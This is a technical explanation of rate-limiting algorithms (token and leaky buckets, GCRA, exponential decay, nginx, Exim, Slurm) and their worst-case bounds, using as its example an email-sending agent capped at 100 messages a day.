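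A message to 500 people can never pass, because the refill formula caps the balance at 100 however long the agent has been idle. Bernet and colleagues describe the same problem in networks, where the largest packets are often bigger than the burst that a provider allows, and they suggest ruling out such settings in advance. The company may find this behavior useful, because the capacity also limits the number of recipients of any one message. But the limiter should then report the refusal to the agent as permanent, since retrying later won't help.

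This protection depends on applying the cap before the test. 3GPP, which writes standards for mobile networks, gives a version of the algorithm for packets of varying size that applies the cap after the test. The order makes no difference to an action that needs *b* tokens or fewer, since a full bucket has enough tokens for it. But if the email limiter worked this way, a bucket that had been full for four days would have 500 tokens at the test, and the message to 500 people would pass.

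Bernet and colleagues call the ordinary test "strict" and compare it with a "loose" one. A loose bucket admits an action if its balance is above zero, then subtracts the full number of tokens the action requires, even if the balance goes negative. With one token left, it would admit the message to 500 people and drop to −499. It would then refuse everything for about five days, even a message to one person. The long-run average still holds, but the company loses control over the size of a burst, and refusing later messages doesn't undo the harm from a bad one already sent to 500 customers.

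Loose accounting is hard to avoid when how much of the limit an action uses is known only afterward, as with the length of a language model's output. The strict test can be used for an email because its recipients are known before it is sent.

### The leaky bucket as a meter

Engineers use the name "leaky bucket" for two algorithms. In one, the bucket is a number that the limiter uses to decide whether to admit an action, and in the other it is a queue where actions wait.

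The number in the first version is a level, which starts at zero. Each admitted action raises the level by its cost, and the level drains at the constant rate *r*. When the agent asks to do something that costs *c*, the limiter sets

level = max(0, level − *r* × elapsed time)

and admits the action if level + *c* ≤ *b*. It then adds *c* to the level. An action that would make the bucket overflow leaves the level as it was.

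This is the token bucket in mirror image, with the level showing how many tokens are missing. To prove it, give both buckets the same *b* and *r*, and start the token bucket full and the meter empty. At that moment level = *b* − tokens. The equation stays true whatever happens next:

- As time passes, tokens becomes min(*b*, tokens + *r* × elapsed time). Subtracting this from *b* gives max(0, *b* − tokens − *r* × elapsed time), which is exactly the meter's new level.
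- When an action arrives, the meter checks whether level + *c* ≤ *b*. Replacing the level with *b* − tokens turns this into *c* ≤ tokens, the token bucket's own test. The two limiters therefore make the same decision.
- If they admit the action, the tokens fall by *c* and the level rises by *c*. If they refuse it, neither number changes.

The two algorithms therefore admit the same actions, regardless of when the actions occur or how many tokens each one uses. At noon on Monday, the token bucket holds 11.5 tokens and the meter stands at 88.5, so both allow 11 more emails. 3GPP makes the same substitution in one line.

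A worked example in *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* is small enough to check by hand. The bucket holds four tokens and gains one every three milliseconds, and a packet arrives every millisecond. The chapter gives the tokens, and subtracting them from four gives the level:

| Arrival (ms) | Tokens before | Level before | Level if admitted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Admit |
| 1 | 3⅓ | ⅔ | 1⅔ | Admit |
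| 2 | 2⅔ | 1⅓ | 2⅓ | Admit |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Admit |
| 4 | 1⅓ | 2⅔ | 3⅔ | Admit |
| 5 | ⅔ | 3⅓ | 4⅓ | Refuse |

The equivalence fails if refused actions also raise the level. In Turner's 1986 description, the counter rises with every packet the user sends, which, read literally, includes packets the network discards. Under that rule, an email agent that has reached its limit and retries once a minute for an hour adds 60 to the level, which takes 14.4 hours to drain. A token bucket would treat the agent the same way only if it removed tokens for refused emails and let the token count go negative.

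### The leaky bucket as a queue

In the second algorithm, emails join a line and the limiter releases them in order, one every 14.4 minutes. It refuses an email only if the line is full. Bernet and colleagues mainly use "leaky bucket" in this sense. They assign leaky buckets to shaping (delaying traffic so that it leaves at a steady rate) and token buckets to checking traffic that arrives from another device. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* calls the leaky bucket and the token bucket "completely equivalent", but it is referring to the meter, so it doesn't contradict Bernet and colleagues.

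Suppose the line has 99 places and is empty when the agent submits 100 emails at 09:00 on Monday. The first leaves immediately and the other 99 wait. The second leaves at 09:14:24 and the last at 08:45:36 on Tuesday. By noon on Monday, customers have received 13 emails, whereas with the meter they would have received all 100 at 09:00.

The queue nevertheless accepts the same emails as the token bucket in the earlier trace. At 09:10 all 99 places are still taken, so it refuses the new email. At 09:15 one place is free, so it accepts one email. At noon 11 places are free, so it accepts 11 of the 20 emails. Unlike the token bucket, the queue never releases two emails close together, however long the agent has been idle, and it sends some emails nearly a day after the agent wrote them.

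A token bucket can delay actions as well as refuse them, if the limiter holds each action until the bucket has enough tokens for it. Bernet and colleagues give the release time as the later of the action's arrival and the moment the bucket has enough tokens. With a full bucket of 100 tokens, the limiter would release the first 100 emails at once and then space out the rest. A leaky-bucket queue can't release such a burst because it has no stored allowance.

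### The generic cell rate algorithm

The token bucket and the meter each store an amount and a time. The generic cell rate algorithm (GCRA) makes the same decisions from a single stored time. The International Telecommunication Union's recommendation I.371 (ITU, 2004) gives the GCRA in two forms, a "continuous-state leaky bucket", which is the meter, and a "virtual scheduling algorithm".

The virtual scheduling form stores the theoretical arrival time (TAT), which is when the next action would be due if the agent acted at exactly the permitted rate. It has two settings. The increment is the gap between actions at that rate, and the tolerance is how far ahead of the TAT an action may arrive. When an action arrives at time *t*, the limiter applies this rule:

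- If *t* < TAT − tolerance, the action is too early. The limiter refuses it and leaves the TAT unchanged.
- Otherwise the limiter admits the action and sets TAT = max(*t*, TAT) + increment.

To convert a token bucket into these terms, think of the TAT as the time at which the bucket will next be full. Each missing token takes one increment to replace, so if *m* tokens are missing, the bucket will be full *m* increments from now. An email needs at least one token, so at most *b* − 1 tokens may be missing. The TAT may therefore be at most *b* − 1 increments ahead, and that is the tolerance:

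increment = 1/*r*, tolerance = (*b* − 1)/*r*

For the email agent, the increment is 14.4 minutes and the tolerance is 99 × 14.4 = 1,425.6 minutes, or 23 hours 45 minutes 36 seconds. Applied to the requests in the earlier trace, these settings give the same decisions:

| Email | TAT before | Earliest time allowed | Decision | TAT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00, 1st | Monday 09:00 | Sunday 09:14:24 | Admit | Monday 09:14:24 |
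| Monday 09:00, 100th | Tuesday 08:45:36 | Monday 09:00 | Admit | Tuesday 09:00 |
| Monday 09:10 | Tuesday 09:00 | Monday 09:14:24 | Refuse | Tuesday 09:00 |
| Monday 09:15 | Tuesday 09:00 | Monday 09:14:24 | Admit | Tuesday 09:14:24 |
| Monday 12:00, 11th | Tuesday 11:38:24 | Monday 11:52:48 | Admit | Tuesday 11:52:48 |
| Monday 12:00, 12th | Tuesday 11:52:48 | Monday 12:07:12 | Refuse | Tuesday 11:52:48 |

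The 100th email in the burst arrives at exactly the earliest time allowed, so it passes. If the developer requires *t* to be strictly later than TAT − tolerance, the limiter allows a burst of only 99.

The max(*t*, TAT) in the update has the same effect as the cap on a token bucket. After a week without emails, the TAT is a week in the past, and the update brings it forward to the present before adding the increment. If the limiter added the increment to the old TAT instead, the idle week would count as credit, and the agent could send 800 emails at once.

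*Token Bucket Rate Limiting* works backwards from the two GCRA settings to the bucket size, but its formula contains a slip. If *T* is the increment, the formula should be (tolerance + *T*)/*T*, but it is printed as (tolerance + 1)/*T*. The two agree only when the increment is one unit of time. With the email settings in minutes, the printed formula gives about 99.07 and the corrected one gives 100. The settings also go by different names. *Generic Cell Rate Algorithm*, a short reference page at Columbia University, lists the tolerance as both the "limit" and the "cell delay variation tolerance".

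The GCRA can also give larger actions more weight. An action that uses *c* tokens moves the TAT forward by *c* increments, and its tolerance is *b* − *c* increments, because the bucket must already hold *c* tokens. A message to 30 people could arrive at most 16.8 hours before the current TAT and would then move the TAT forward by 7.2 hours. The original algorithm didn't need this because ATM cells are all the same size. The later recommendation Y.1221 (ITU, 2010) covers internet traffic and sets out token bucket, leaky bucket and virtual scheduling versions that count bytes.

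Storing a time makes it easy to work out when the agent may try again. When the limiter refuses the email at 09:10, the next allowed time is TAT − tolerance, or 09:14:24. *ATS token timing* (Seaman, 2021) describes a scheduler for network traffic that stores the time at which a token bucket would have been empty. Seaman prefers this to a token count partly because it lets the scheduler assign each piece of traffic a future departure time, whereas a token bucket, as usually described, would discard it.

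The same idea explains why the meter and the queue accept the same emails. In a queue, each email leaves one increment after the previous one, or immediately if nothing is ahead of it and a full increment has passed since the last one left. Its release time is therefore max(*t*, TAT). With 99 places in the line, the longest possible wait is 99 increments, which equals the tolerance. Both limiters calculate the same schedule and refuse any email that arrives more than 99 increments ahead of it. The queue holds an accepted email until its scheduled time, whereas the meter lets it through immediately, which is why the meter's schedule is called "virtual".

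### How nginx runs both versions

The web server nginx includes a limiter that can act as either a meter or a queue. Its documentation, *Module ngx_http_limit_req_module*, describes the method only as "leaky bucket". An administrator sets a rate and a burst size. By default, the limiter delays requests that arrive faster than the rate and returns an error once the excess passes the burst size. The `nodelay` setting turns the delays off, and the `delay` setting lets a chosen number of excess requests through before the delays begin.

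The source code, nginx's *ngx_http_limit_req_module*, shows that all three arrangements share one record. For each key the limiter stores a number called the excess and the time of the last update. A key's first request sets the excess to zero. For every later request, the limiter calculates

excess = max(0, excess − rate × elapsed time + 1)

and refuses the request if the result is greater than the burst size, leaving the stored excess as it was. Otherwise it stores the result. This is the leaky bucket as a meter, except that the excess is always one less than the level just after an admission. The true capacity is therefore the burst size plus one.

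The documentation's example allows one request a second with a burst size of 5. If seven requests arrive together from a new client, the code treats them as follows:

| Request | Default | `delay=3` | `nodelay` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |
| 2nd | After 1 second | Immediate | Immediate |
| 3rd | After 2 seconds | Immediate | Immediate |
| 4th | After 3 seconds | Immediate | Immediate |
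| 5th | After 4 seconds | After 1 second | Immediate |
| 6th | After 5 seconds | After 2 seconds | Immediate |
| 7th | Refused | Refused | Refused |

By default, the limiter delays each request by the excess divided by the rate, which spaces the requests exactly one second apart. According to the documentation, this configuration allows bursts "not exceeding 5 requests", but with `nodelay` the limiter lets six through at once.

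Users can easily misread the burst size as an addition to a windowed count. *ngx_http_limit_req_module documentation should specify rate_limit work on millisecond basis*, a report to the software's developers by alexgarel, describes setting a rate of 6,000 requests a minute and a burst size of 100, believing the 100 would be added to the 6,000. The limiter, running in a trial mode that blocks nothing, then logged that it would have rejected a client that made 154 requests. A rate of 6,000 a minute is one request every 10 milliseconds, and the bucket had room for 101. If the 154 requests arrived within half a second, the refill could not have covered the other 53. Allowing 6,000 requests at once would have required a burst size of 5,999.

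For the email agent, a burst size of 99 with `nodelay` would give the right capacity, but nginx can't be set to a rate of 100 emails a day. The slowest rate it accepts is one request a minute, or 1,440 a day. It stores rates in thousandths of a request per second and rounds down, so one a minute becomes 0.016 a second, or about 1,382 a day. Even if a developer changed the code to accept daily rates, 100 a day would round down to 0.001 a second, and the agent's long-run limit would be 86 emails a day.

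## In what sense is refilling a bucket a form of decay?

When a token bucket gains a token, the limiter loses part of its record of what the agent has done. The limiter records an email only as a missing token, so once the token is back, the email no longer affects any decision. Engineers describe this process as either decay or recharging. Desgats writes of a leaky bucket that may be full "despite its decay", while the programmer Tony Finch, writing as fanf (2024), prefers the image of a battery that recharges at a fixed rate.

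Decay here means how a past action stops counting against the limit over time. Every limiter described so far has some form of it. The forms differ so much that an email can count for a few minutes under one limit of "100 a day" and for more than a day under another.

### How long one email counts

Suppose the agent sends a single email at 09:00 on Monday and nothing else:

- A fixed window that resets at midnight counts the email in full for 15 hours and then drops it. If the agent had sent it at 23:59, it would have counted for one minute.
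- A sliding log counts it in full for exactly 24 hours.
- A sliding counter counts it in full until midnight, then reduces its weight evenly throughout Tuesday. The weight reaches zero 39 hours after the agent sent the email.
- A bucket of 100 tokens that gains 100 a day replaces the missing token in 14.4 minutes, so by 09:15 no trace of the email remains.

The bucket drops the email so quickly because it drains at a constant rate, regardless of how old the actions are. If the agent had sent 100 emails at 09:00, the bucket would have taken 24 hours to drain. If we treat the oldest emails as draining first, the first email of that burst would count for 14.4 minutes and the last for 24 hours. How long an email counts therefore depends on how many others the agent sent shortly before it.

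An email counts for at most *b*/*r*, the time a full bucket takes to drain. That is 24 hours for the email agent. If the company cuts the capacity to 10 to prevent large bursts, it falls to 2.4 hours, so the cut also reduces how long past emails count toward the limit.

This matters most for an agent that works steadily. Suppose it sends one email every 15 minutes for a week. Each email drains before the next one arrives, so the level never rises above one. The agent has sent 96 emails in the past day, yet the bucket is in the same state as if the agent had sent none, and the limiter would admit another 100 at once. A sliding log would hold 96 timestamps and admit only four more.

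### Exponential decay

An exponential limiter also stores a level and the time of its last update, but the level drains faster when it is high. It falls at a rate of λ × level, where λ (lambda) is a constant that sets the speed of decay. Each admitted action adds 1, and the limiter refuses an action that would take the level above a ceiling, θ (theta). If the agent does nothing for a time *t*, then

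new level = old level × e^(−λ*t*),

where e is about 2.718. The level falls by half in every period of length ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ, which is the half-life.

Under this rule, an email sent a time *t* ago contributes e^(−λ*t*) to the level, whatever else the agent has done, and the level is the sum of these contributions. Radioactive decay works the same way, since each atom's chance of decaying in the next hour doesn't depend on how many others are left. A bucket's total also falls with time, but this is decay only in a looser sense, because no email has a contribution that depends only on its age.

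If the email agent's exponential limiter has θ = 100 and λ = 1 per day, its level drains at 100 emails a day when it is at the ceiling, as fast as a bucket with *b* = 100 and *r* = 100 per day. But the exponential limiter drains more slowly as the level falls, so at a level of 50 it drains at only 50 a day.

After a full burst, half the allowance returns in 12 hours under linear drain and in 16.6 hours under exponential decay. After 24 hours the bucket has recovered completely and the exponential limiter has recovered 63%, which is 1 − 1/e. (In a comparison of the two methods, fanf (2025) gives this figure as 67%, apparently a slip.) The table shows how much of a 100-email burst at 09:00 on Monday each limiter still counts:

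| Limiter | Monday 21:00 | Tuesday 09:00 | Wednesday 09:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, reset at midnight | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Sliding log | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Sliding counter | 100 | 62.5 | 0 |
| Leaky bucket | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | 60.7 | 36.8 | 13.5 |

The exponential limiter's level also reflects steady sending. If the agent sends one email every 15 minutes for a week, the level settles at about 96, and the limiter admits four more, as the sliding log does. But the level takes several days to build up, and is only about 61 after the first day.

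In his 2024 article, fanf points out that a moving average, which is a form of exponential decay, gives a meaningful measure of a sender's rate and uses no more storage than a traditional leaky bucket. An administrator can therefore use it in a trial run that blocks nothing, or to divert suspicious messages to quarantine. A bucket's level is less informative because it stays near zero whether the agent sends five emails a day or 95, if it spaces them out.

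### Catching an agent that is slightly too fast

The difference in decay also affects how soon a limiter refuses an agent that exceeds the permitted rate without sending a burst. fanf (2026) calculates that a client that starts with a full bucket and runs at *a* times the permitted rate can make *qa*/(*a* − 1) requests before its first refusal, where *q* is the size of the bucket. This comes to 2*q* at twice the permitted rate, and to much more when the excess is small.

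If the email agent sends one message every ten minutes, or 144 a day, the bucket loses 144 tokens a day and gains 100. The 100 tokens it started with therefore last more than two days, and the first refusal comes after about 327 emails.

Under exponential decay, an agent that starts from zero and sends 144 emails a day has a level of approximately 144 × (1 − e^(−*t*)) after *t* days. The level reaches 100 after about 28.5 hours, and the limiter first refuses an email after about 171 have been sent. The bucket lets nearly twice as many through because it drains 100 emails a day from the start, while the exponential limiter removes very little when its level is low.

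### The most an exponential limiter can admit

Despite this difference, the two limiters have the same maximum. Over any interval of length τ, the number of emails admitted equals the rise in the level plus the amount drained, since every email either remains in the level or has drained from it.

The level can rise by at most θ, from zero to the ceiling. It drains at a rate of λ × level, which is never more than λθ, so at most λθτ can drain in the interval. Adding the two gives

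maximum = θ + λθτ = θ(1 + λτ).

An agent reaches this maximum by starting from an empty record, sending θ emails at once, and then sending another whenever there is room. With θ = 100 and λ = 1 per day, it can send 200 emails in 24 hours, the same as with the token bucket.

The derivation assumes the agent can send fractions of an email. In practice, the level must fall from 100 to 99 before another email fits, and it drains slightly more slowly as it falls. The wait is therefore about 14.5 minutes instead of 14.4, which makes the true maximum 199.

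The agent can also send 200 emails in a day under the bucket by spacing them evenly, but under the exponential limiter it has to start with the burst, because the allowance returns at full speed only when the level is high.

### What each shape rewards

With a fixed window, the agent gains by waiting for the reset and loses any allowance it hasn't used by then. A sliding log has no common reset, but it returns each bit of allowance one window after the agent used it, so with a one-day window, a burst makes room for another a day later. For these reasons, fanf argues that both kinds of window push clients into a cycle of bursts and pauses, which is bad for servers and annoying for developers.

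A bucket steadies the pace of a program that keeps retrying. Once the bucket is empty, the program gets one email through every 14.4 minutes instead of a new batch the next day. But the bucket doesn't prevent daily bursts. An agent that waits until 09:00 every day and then sends everything it can still sends 100 emails a day, as many as it could by sending evenly.

Under exponential decay, an agent with the same habit can send 100 emails on the first morning but only 63 on each morning after that, because 37% of the previous day's level still counts against the limit. If it spread its emails evenly, it could send about 99 a day. It can send a large burst again only after a long idle period, with 86 emails available after two days of silence and 95 after three.

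Whether idleness should earn an allowance depends on the purpose of the limit. A bucket admits a full burst on top of the normal rate, which in fanf's view seems too generous only if one ignores that the client was quiet in the previous window. That is a reasonable answer for a server, where a quiet hour offsets a busy one. It is less convincing for the company that checks its outbox every morning. If the agent sends nothing on Monday and 200 bad emails between Tuesday's check and Wednesday's, Monday's silence does not reduce the harm from those emails, whereas the sliding log would have stopped the agent at 100.

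### Exponential decay in a mail server

The mail server Exim has a limiter of this kind, and an example in its manual is close to the email agent's limit. The administrator writes the limit as *m*/*p*, and the example restricts each logged-in user to `100 / 1d`. The manual calls *p* the "smoothing time constant" and says that a sender's past behaviour counts for longer when *p* is larger. *m* is also the size of the largest fast burst. In the terms used above, θ = *m* and λ = 1/*p*.

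Exim calculates an average rate for each sender instead of a sum in which each email counts for less as it ages. But when emails arrive in quick succession, each one raises the average by almost exactly one, so the two methods give nearly the same results.

The manual's example uses the "strict" setting, under which refused messages also raise the measured rate. The rate can then rise far above the limit, and the sender must stop trying to send for ln(peak rate/limit) periods before Exim accepts its mail again.

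Brian Candler asked on the Exim mailing list whether someone who sent a burst of 10,000 emails against a limit of ten an hour would need about 999 hours to recover. A level that drained by ten an hour would take that long to lose the excess. In his reply, *Rate limiting: /strict and /leaky*, Finch (2005) calculated that the wait would be only 6.9 periods, or just under seven hours, since ln(10,000/10) is about 6.9.

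Exponential decay therefore removes a large excess quickly and a small remainder slowly, since falling from 10,000 to 5,000 takes as long as falling from ten to five. In the email agent's case, a faulty program that attempts 10,000 emails in one night would have to stop attempting emails for 4.6 days under the strict setting. If a linear limiter counted refused emails in the same way, the wait would be 99 days.

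Some changes to the settings also erase the record. Exim stores the period *p* as part of the key but doesn't store the limit *m*, so an administrator can lower the limit from 100 to 50 and each user's past emails still count. Changing the period from one day to two, however, starts everyone with a blank record.

### Penalties and half-lives

Exponential decay can also apply to a penalty. Networks on the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which destinations they can reach. A faulty connection may make a network repeatedly announce and withdraw the same route, and other networks must spend processing time on every change. Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan (1998), in *BGP Route Flap Damping*, specify a score for each route that rises with each withdrawal and decays exponentially. They chose exponential decay because past instability then affects the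 score for a fairly long time, and the decay slows as time goes on.

A router stops using a route when its score passes a cutoff, and starts using it again only when the score has fallen below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two prolongs the penalty. If the company gave its email limiter a cutoff of 100 and a lower threshold of 50, an agent that sent a full burst would be blocked for 16.6 hours. With only the cutoff, it could send its next email after 14.5 minutes. Villamizar and colleagues also recommend slower decay while a route is unreachable, so that its score doesn't clear merely because it is out of service. A company could also slow the decay for an agent it has suspended.

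If the half-life is too short, a route can keep failing indefinitely without reaching the cutoff. Suppose each withdrawal adds 1 to the score, the route goes down every ten minutes, and the half-life is also ten minutes. The score after successive withdrawals is then 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. It approaches 2 but never reaches it, so a cutoff of 2 or more has no effect.

A long half-life has the opposite drawback of permitting a larger burst. Meta's *Data.MovingAverageRateLimiter*, an open-source limiter, takes a rate and a half-life as its settings, which imply a ceiling of rate × half-life/ln 2. According to a comment in the code, with a limit of one request a second and a half-life of 600 seconds, the limiter would admit at least 865 requests before refusing any. Similarly, a company that set a limit of 100 emails a day with a half-life of one day would allow a burst of 144.

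To prevent this initial spike, Meta's code starts each new client with a record close to the limit, as if the client had already been busy. But the protection lasts only until the client stops sending requests. After an hour without requests, or six half-lives, the record has fallen to 1/64 of the limit, and the client can make about 850 requests at once.

### A total that fades

Decay can also turn an apparently fixed total into a rate. Slurm, which schedules jobs on shared computing clusters, has a setting called `GrpTRESMins`. Slurm's *Resource Limits* defines it as the total number of resource minutes that a group's past, present and future jobs may use. When a group reaches the limit, Slurm stops its running jobs and admits no new ones. According to the same entry, recorded usage decays with a half-life that the administrator sets, so the cap refills.

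The decay surprised some administrators. In *GrpTRESMins and GrpTRESRaw usage*, a discussion on the Slurm users' mailing list, one participant was using a half-life of 14 days and hoped the decay might not affect a cluster whose longest jobs ran for seven days. Another explained that Slurm multiplies the accumulated usage by a number slightly below one every five minutes, regardless of job length.

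A half-life of 14 days makes λ about 0.05 per day, so a group that stays at its ceiling regains about 5% of the supposed total every day. By the formula θ(1 + λτ), it can use 19 times that total over a year.

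## How much can an agent do in the worst case under each algorithm?

A limiter's worst-case envelope is a function that gives the largest number of actions the limiter can admit in any interval of length τ. For the company that checks its outbox each morning, the value at 24 hours is the most emails the agent could have sent since the last check. This maximum holds however the agent times its emails, so the company doesn't have to predict how the agent will behave.

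The idea comes from research on delays in networks. The thesis *A Calculus for Network Delay and a Note on Topologies* (Cruz, 1987) described each user's traffic by a "burstiness constraint" that keeps the data in any interval below a value that depends on the interval's length. This constraint needs no probabilities, whereas the usual analyses of the time modelled traffic as random and so depended on assumptions about how users behave. The thesis also studied a mechanism that can enforce the constraint on any stream of data. Two journal papers followed in 1991, the first being *A calculus for network delay. I. Network elements in isolation* (Cruz, 1991). *On Bounds on Cumulative Teletraffic Using Min-Plus Convolution* (Borys, 2012) credits the pair with starting the field now called network calculus.

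### Where an interval begins and ends

Each interval below includes its start time but not its end time. For example, the 24 hours from 09:00 on Monday include an email sent at exactly 09:00 that day but not one sent at 09:00 on Tuesday.

Whether the interval includes both endpoints matters because bursts can fall exactly one window apart. A sliding log that stops counting each email when it is 24 hours old can admit 100 emails at 09:00 on Monday and another 100 at 09:00 on Tuesday. An interval that included both endpoints would contain all 200, even though the limiter worked correctly.

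The convention also changes the token bucket's total by one. An agent that empties a full bucket of 100 tokens at 09:00 on Monday and then sends one email every 14.4 minutes sends its 200th email at exactly 09:00 on Tuesday. That email belongs to the next interval, so the count for the day is 199. The earlier figure of 200 for the bucket includes that email.

### Deriving the envelopes

In the formulas below, ⌈*x*⌉ means *x* rounded up to a whole number.

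A fixed window admits at most *L* actions between resets, so its envelope depends on how many windows an interval can touch. An interval of any length, however short, can straddle a reset and touch two. An interval of exactly 24 hours can still touch only two, but one of 25 hours can begin just before one midnight and end after the next, and so touch three. In general the number is ⌈τ/*W*⌉ + 1, and the envelope is

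(⌈τ/*W*⌉ + 1) × *L*.

The agent reaches the maximum by sending *L* emails at the end of the first window and *L* in each window after that. If the first email starts the window instead, the maximum is one lower.

For a sliding log, cut the interval into pieces no longer than *W*. There are ⌈τ/*W*⌉ pieces, and the log admits at most *L* actions in each, so the envelope is

⌈τ/*W*⌉ × *L*.

The agent reaches this by sending *L* emails at the start of the interval and another *L* each time the previous batch expires.

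The token bucket's envelope follows from adding up the tokens. The bucket holds at most *b* at the start of the interval and gains at most *r*τ during it. Each email takes one, and the balance never falls below zero, so the agent can send at most

*b* + *r*τ

emails. The leaky bucket as a meter and the GCRA have the same envelope because they make the same decisions. An internet standard states the bound as a rule for senders. Wroclawski (1997), in *Controlled-Load Network*, requires that "over all time periods" the data sent does not exceed *rT* + *b*, where *T* is the length of the period.

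If the agent sends only whole emails, the bucket holds a whole number of tokens and the convention above applies, the exact maximum is *b* + ⌈*r*τ⌉ − 1. In practice, the simple formula exceeds this by at most one email. It never understates the maximum, so it is safer for choosing settings.

*Token Bucket Rate Limiting* also draws the bound as a graph of everything sent since some starting time. One line rises from zero with slope *r*, and a second runs parallel to it, *b* higher. The sender's total can never cross the upper line. If the total falls below the lower line, the upper line drops by the largest gap so far between the total and the lower line. A sender that has been idle for long therefore can't catch up with one that kept sending.

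A leaky bucket used as a queue releases emails at least 1/*r* apart, so an interval of length τ contains at most ⌈*r*τ⌉ emails. That is never more than *r*τ + 1, the envelope of a token bucket with a capacity of one. The bound applies to emails leaving the queue, not to those joining it.

The sliding counter behaves like the log over short intervals and almost like the fixed window over long ones. If the agent sends a burst of *L* at the end of one window, its total can reach about *L*(1 + *x*) by the time a fraction *x* of the next window has passed. With *L* = 100 and a one-day window, *Lx* is only 0.07 one minute after midnight, so the agent can still send at most 100 in a minute. By the end of that day, the total can reach 199.

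The same pattern holds over longer periods, though rounding slightly lowers the maximum. After any day on which the agent sent something, the limiter admits at most 99 emails the next day, because the 100th would fit only at midnight. A 30-day interval can overlap 31 calendar days, so the agent can send at most 100 emails on the first day and 99 on each of the other 30, for a total of 3,070.

### The running example

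This table gives the exact maximum for each limiter when the nominal limit is 100 emails a day. The two kinds of bucket and the queue use *r* = 100 a day, and the token bucket has *b* = 100. The exponential limiter has a ceiling of 100 and λ = 1 per day.

| Limiter | One minute | 24 hours | 30 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 200 | 200 | 3,100 | 36,600 |
| Sliding log | 100 | 100 | 3,000 | 36,500 |
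| Sliding counter | 100 | 199 | 3,070 | 36,235 |
| Token bucket, leaky bucket as a meter, GCRA | 100 | 199 | 3,099 | 36,599 |
| Exponential | 100 | 199 | 3,084 | 36,417 |
| Leaky bucket as a queue | 1 | 100 | 3,000 | 36,500 |

The exponential limiter's totals are slightly below the bucket's because an agent at the ceiling waits about 14.47 minutes for each further email instead of 14.4. The sliding counter's figures are for a limiter that includes the new email in its estimate before comparing the estimate with 100. Under the looser test in Johnston's code, the figures become 101, 200, 3,100 and 36,600.

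Guan rates the accuracy of fixed windows as low, token buckets as medium and sliding logs as high. That order fits the first column of the table, where the fixed window allows twice as many emails as the bucket. But over 24 hours the two differ by one email, so a company that inspects once a day gains almost nothing from replacing the fixed window with a bucket of 100 tokens.

Only the sliding log and the queue limit an agent to 100 actions in any 24-hour interval. The log allows all 100 in the same second, while the queue never allows two within 14 minutes of each other.

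### Which interval to read

With a daily check, the right interval is 24 hours plus the time the employee needs to notice a bad email and stop the agent. If the employee opens the outbox at nine and stops the agent at eleven, the agent has had 26 hours since the previous check began. In that time it can send up to 300 emails under the fixed window, because 26 hours can touch three calendar days. It can send up to 200 under the sliding log, because a second batch can go out as soon as the first expires, and up to 208 under the token bucket.

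The log has lost most of its advantage in two hours. Its envelope jumps by 100 emails just after each whole day, while the bucket's rises by about four emails an hour. Lengthening the log's window to 26 hours, as suggested earlier for late checks, brings the maximum back to 100 and still allows about 92 emails a day in the long run.

Delays after the limiter have a similar effect. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* points out that traffic can satisfy a bucket at one router and violate the same bucket at a later one, because packets bunch up on the way. Suppose the mail server sometimes holds messages for up to six hours. The emails that customers receive in a given 24 hours may have passed the limiter at any time over 30 hours, so the company has to use the envelope's value for 30 hours, which is 200 for the sliding log. The agent could send 100 emails at 09:00 on Monday that the server holds until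 15:00, and another 100 at 09:00 on Tuesday that it sends immediately.

### Choosing the capacity and the refill rate

The table shows that a bucket as deep as the daily limit admits about twice that limit in a day. To keep every 24-hour interval to 100 emails, the company needs

*b* + *rW* ≤ 100.

The capacity and a day's refill have to share the 100 between them, so every token of capacity lowers the sustained rate by one email a day:

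| Capacity *b* | Refill *r* per day | Time to regain one token | Most in 30 days (*b* + 30*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 14.5 minutes | 2,971 |
| 20 | 80 | 18 minutes | 2,420 |
| 50 | 50 | 28.8 minutes | 1,550 |
| 80 | 20 | 72 minutes | 680 |
| 100 | 0 | Never | 100 |

The last row is a non-refilling cap.

None of these settings matches a sliding log, which allows a burst of 100 emails and also 100 a day indefinitely. A bucket's maximum total rises in a straight line from *b*, so if *b* is above zero and the total is at most 100 after one day, it can't reach 3,000 after thirty. But a small bucket allows fewer emails before a late inspection. With *b* = 20 and *r* = 80 a day, an agent can send at most 106 emails in 26 hours, compared with 200 under a 24-hour log.

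The company also can't always say which of two buckets is stricter. Wroclawski treats one traffic specification as at least as large as another only if every parameter, including the rate and the bucket depth, supports that ordering, and notes that some pairs can't be ordered. The buckets in the second and third rows of the table are such a pair. The bucket with 20 tokens is stricter over intervals shorter than 24 hours, where the two envelopes cross, and the bucket with 50 is stricter over longer ones. The better choice depends on whether the company worries more about what the agent could do in a night or in a month.

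The capacity and refill rate must also be high enough for the agent to do its work. An agent that sends *n* emails in a single batch each day needs a capacity of at least *n* to send the batch and a refill of at least *n* a day to be ready for the next. The most it can send in a day is the sum of the two, which is at least 2*n*, so a bucket that limits the agent to 100 emails in any day allows a daily batch of at most 50, while a sliding-window log with the same limit would allow 100.

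*The Token Bucket Allocation and Reallocation Problems* (Heckmann, Rohmer and Schmitt, 2001) gives a method for choosing a bucket's capacity and rate when work is less regular. Its example is a recorded film that a server will send over a network, so the amount of data required at each moment is known in advance. Infinitely many buckets would let the film through, because a higher rate can offset a lower capacity. The method puts a price on each unit of capacity and each unit of rate, then searches for the cheapest pair. For any given rate, a single pass through the film's data requirements gives the smallest workable capacity. This amounts to running a leaky-bucket meter with no upper limit at that rate and noting the highest level it reaches.

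Suppose the email agent normally sends 30 emails at 09:00 and 20 at 15:00. At a refill rate of 60 a day, the level rises to 30 in the morning, drains by 15 over the next six hours, and rises to 35 in the afternoon. By the next morning it is back at zero. The smallest workable capacity is therefore 35. Other rates give:

| Refill *r* per day | Smallest capacity *b* | Most in 24 hours (*b* + *rW*) |
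|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37.5 | 87.5 |
| 60 | 35 | 95 |
| 70 | 32.5 | 102.5 |
| 80 | 30 | 110 |

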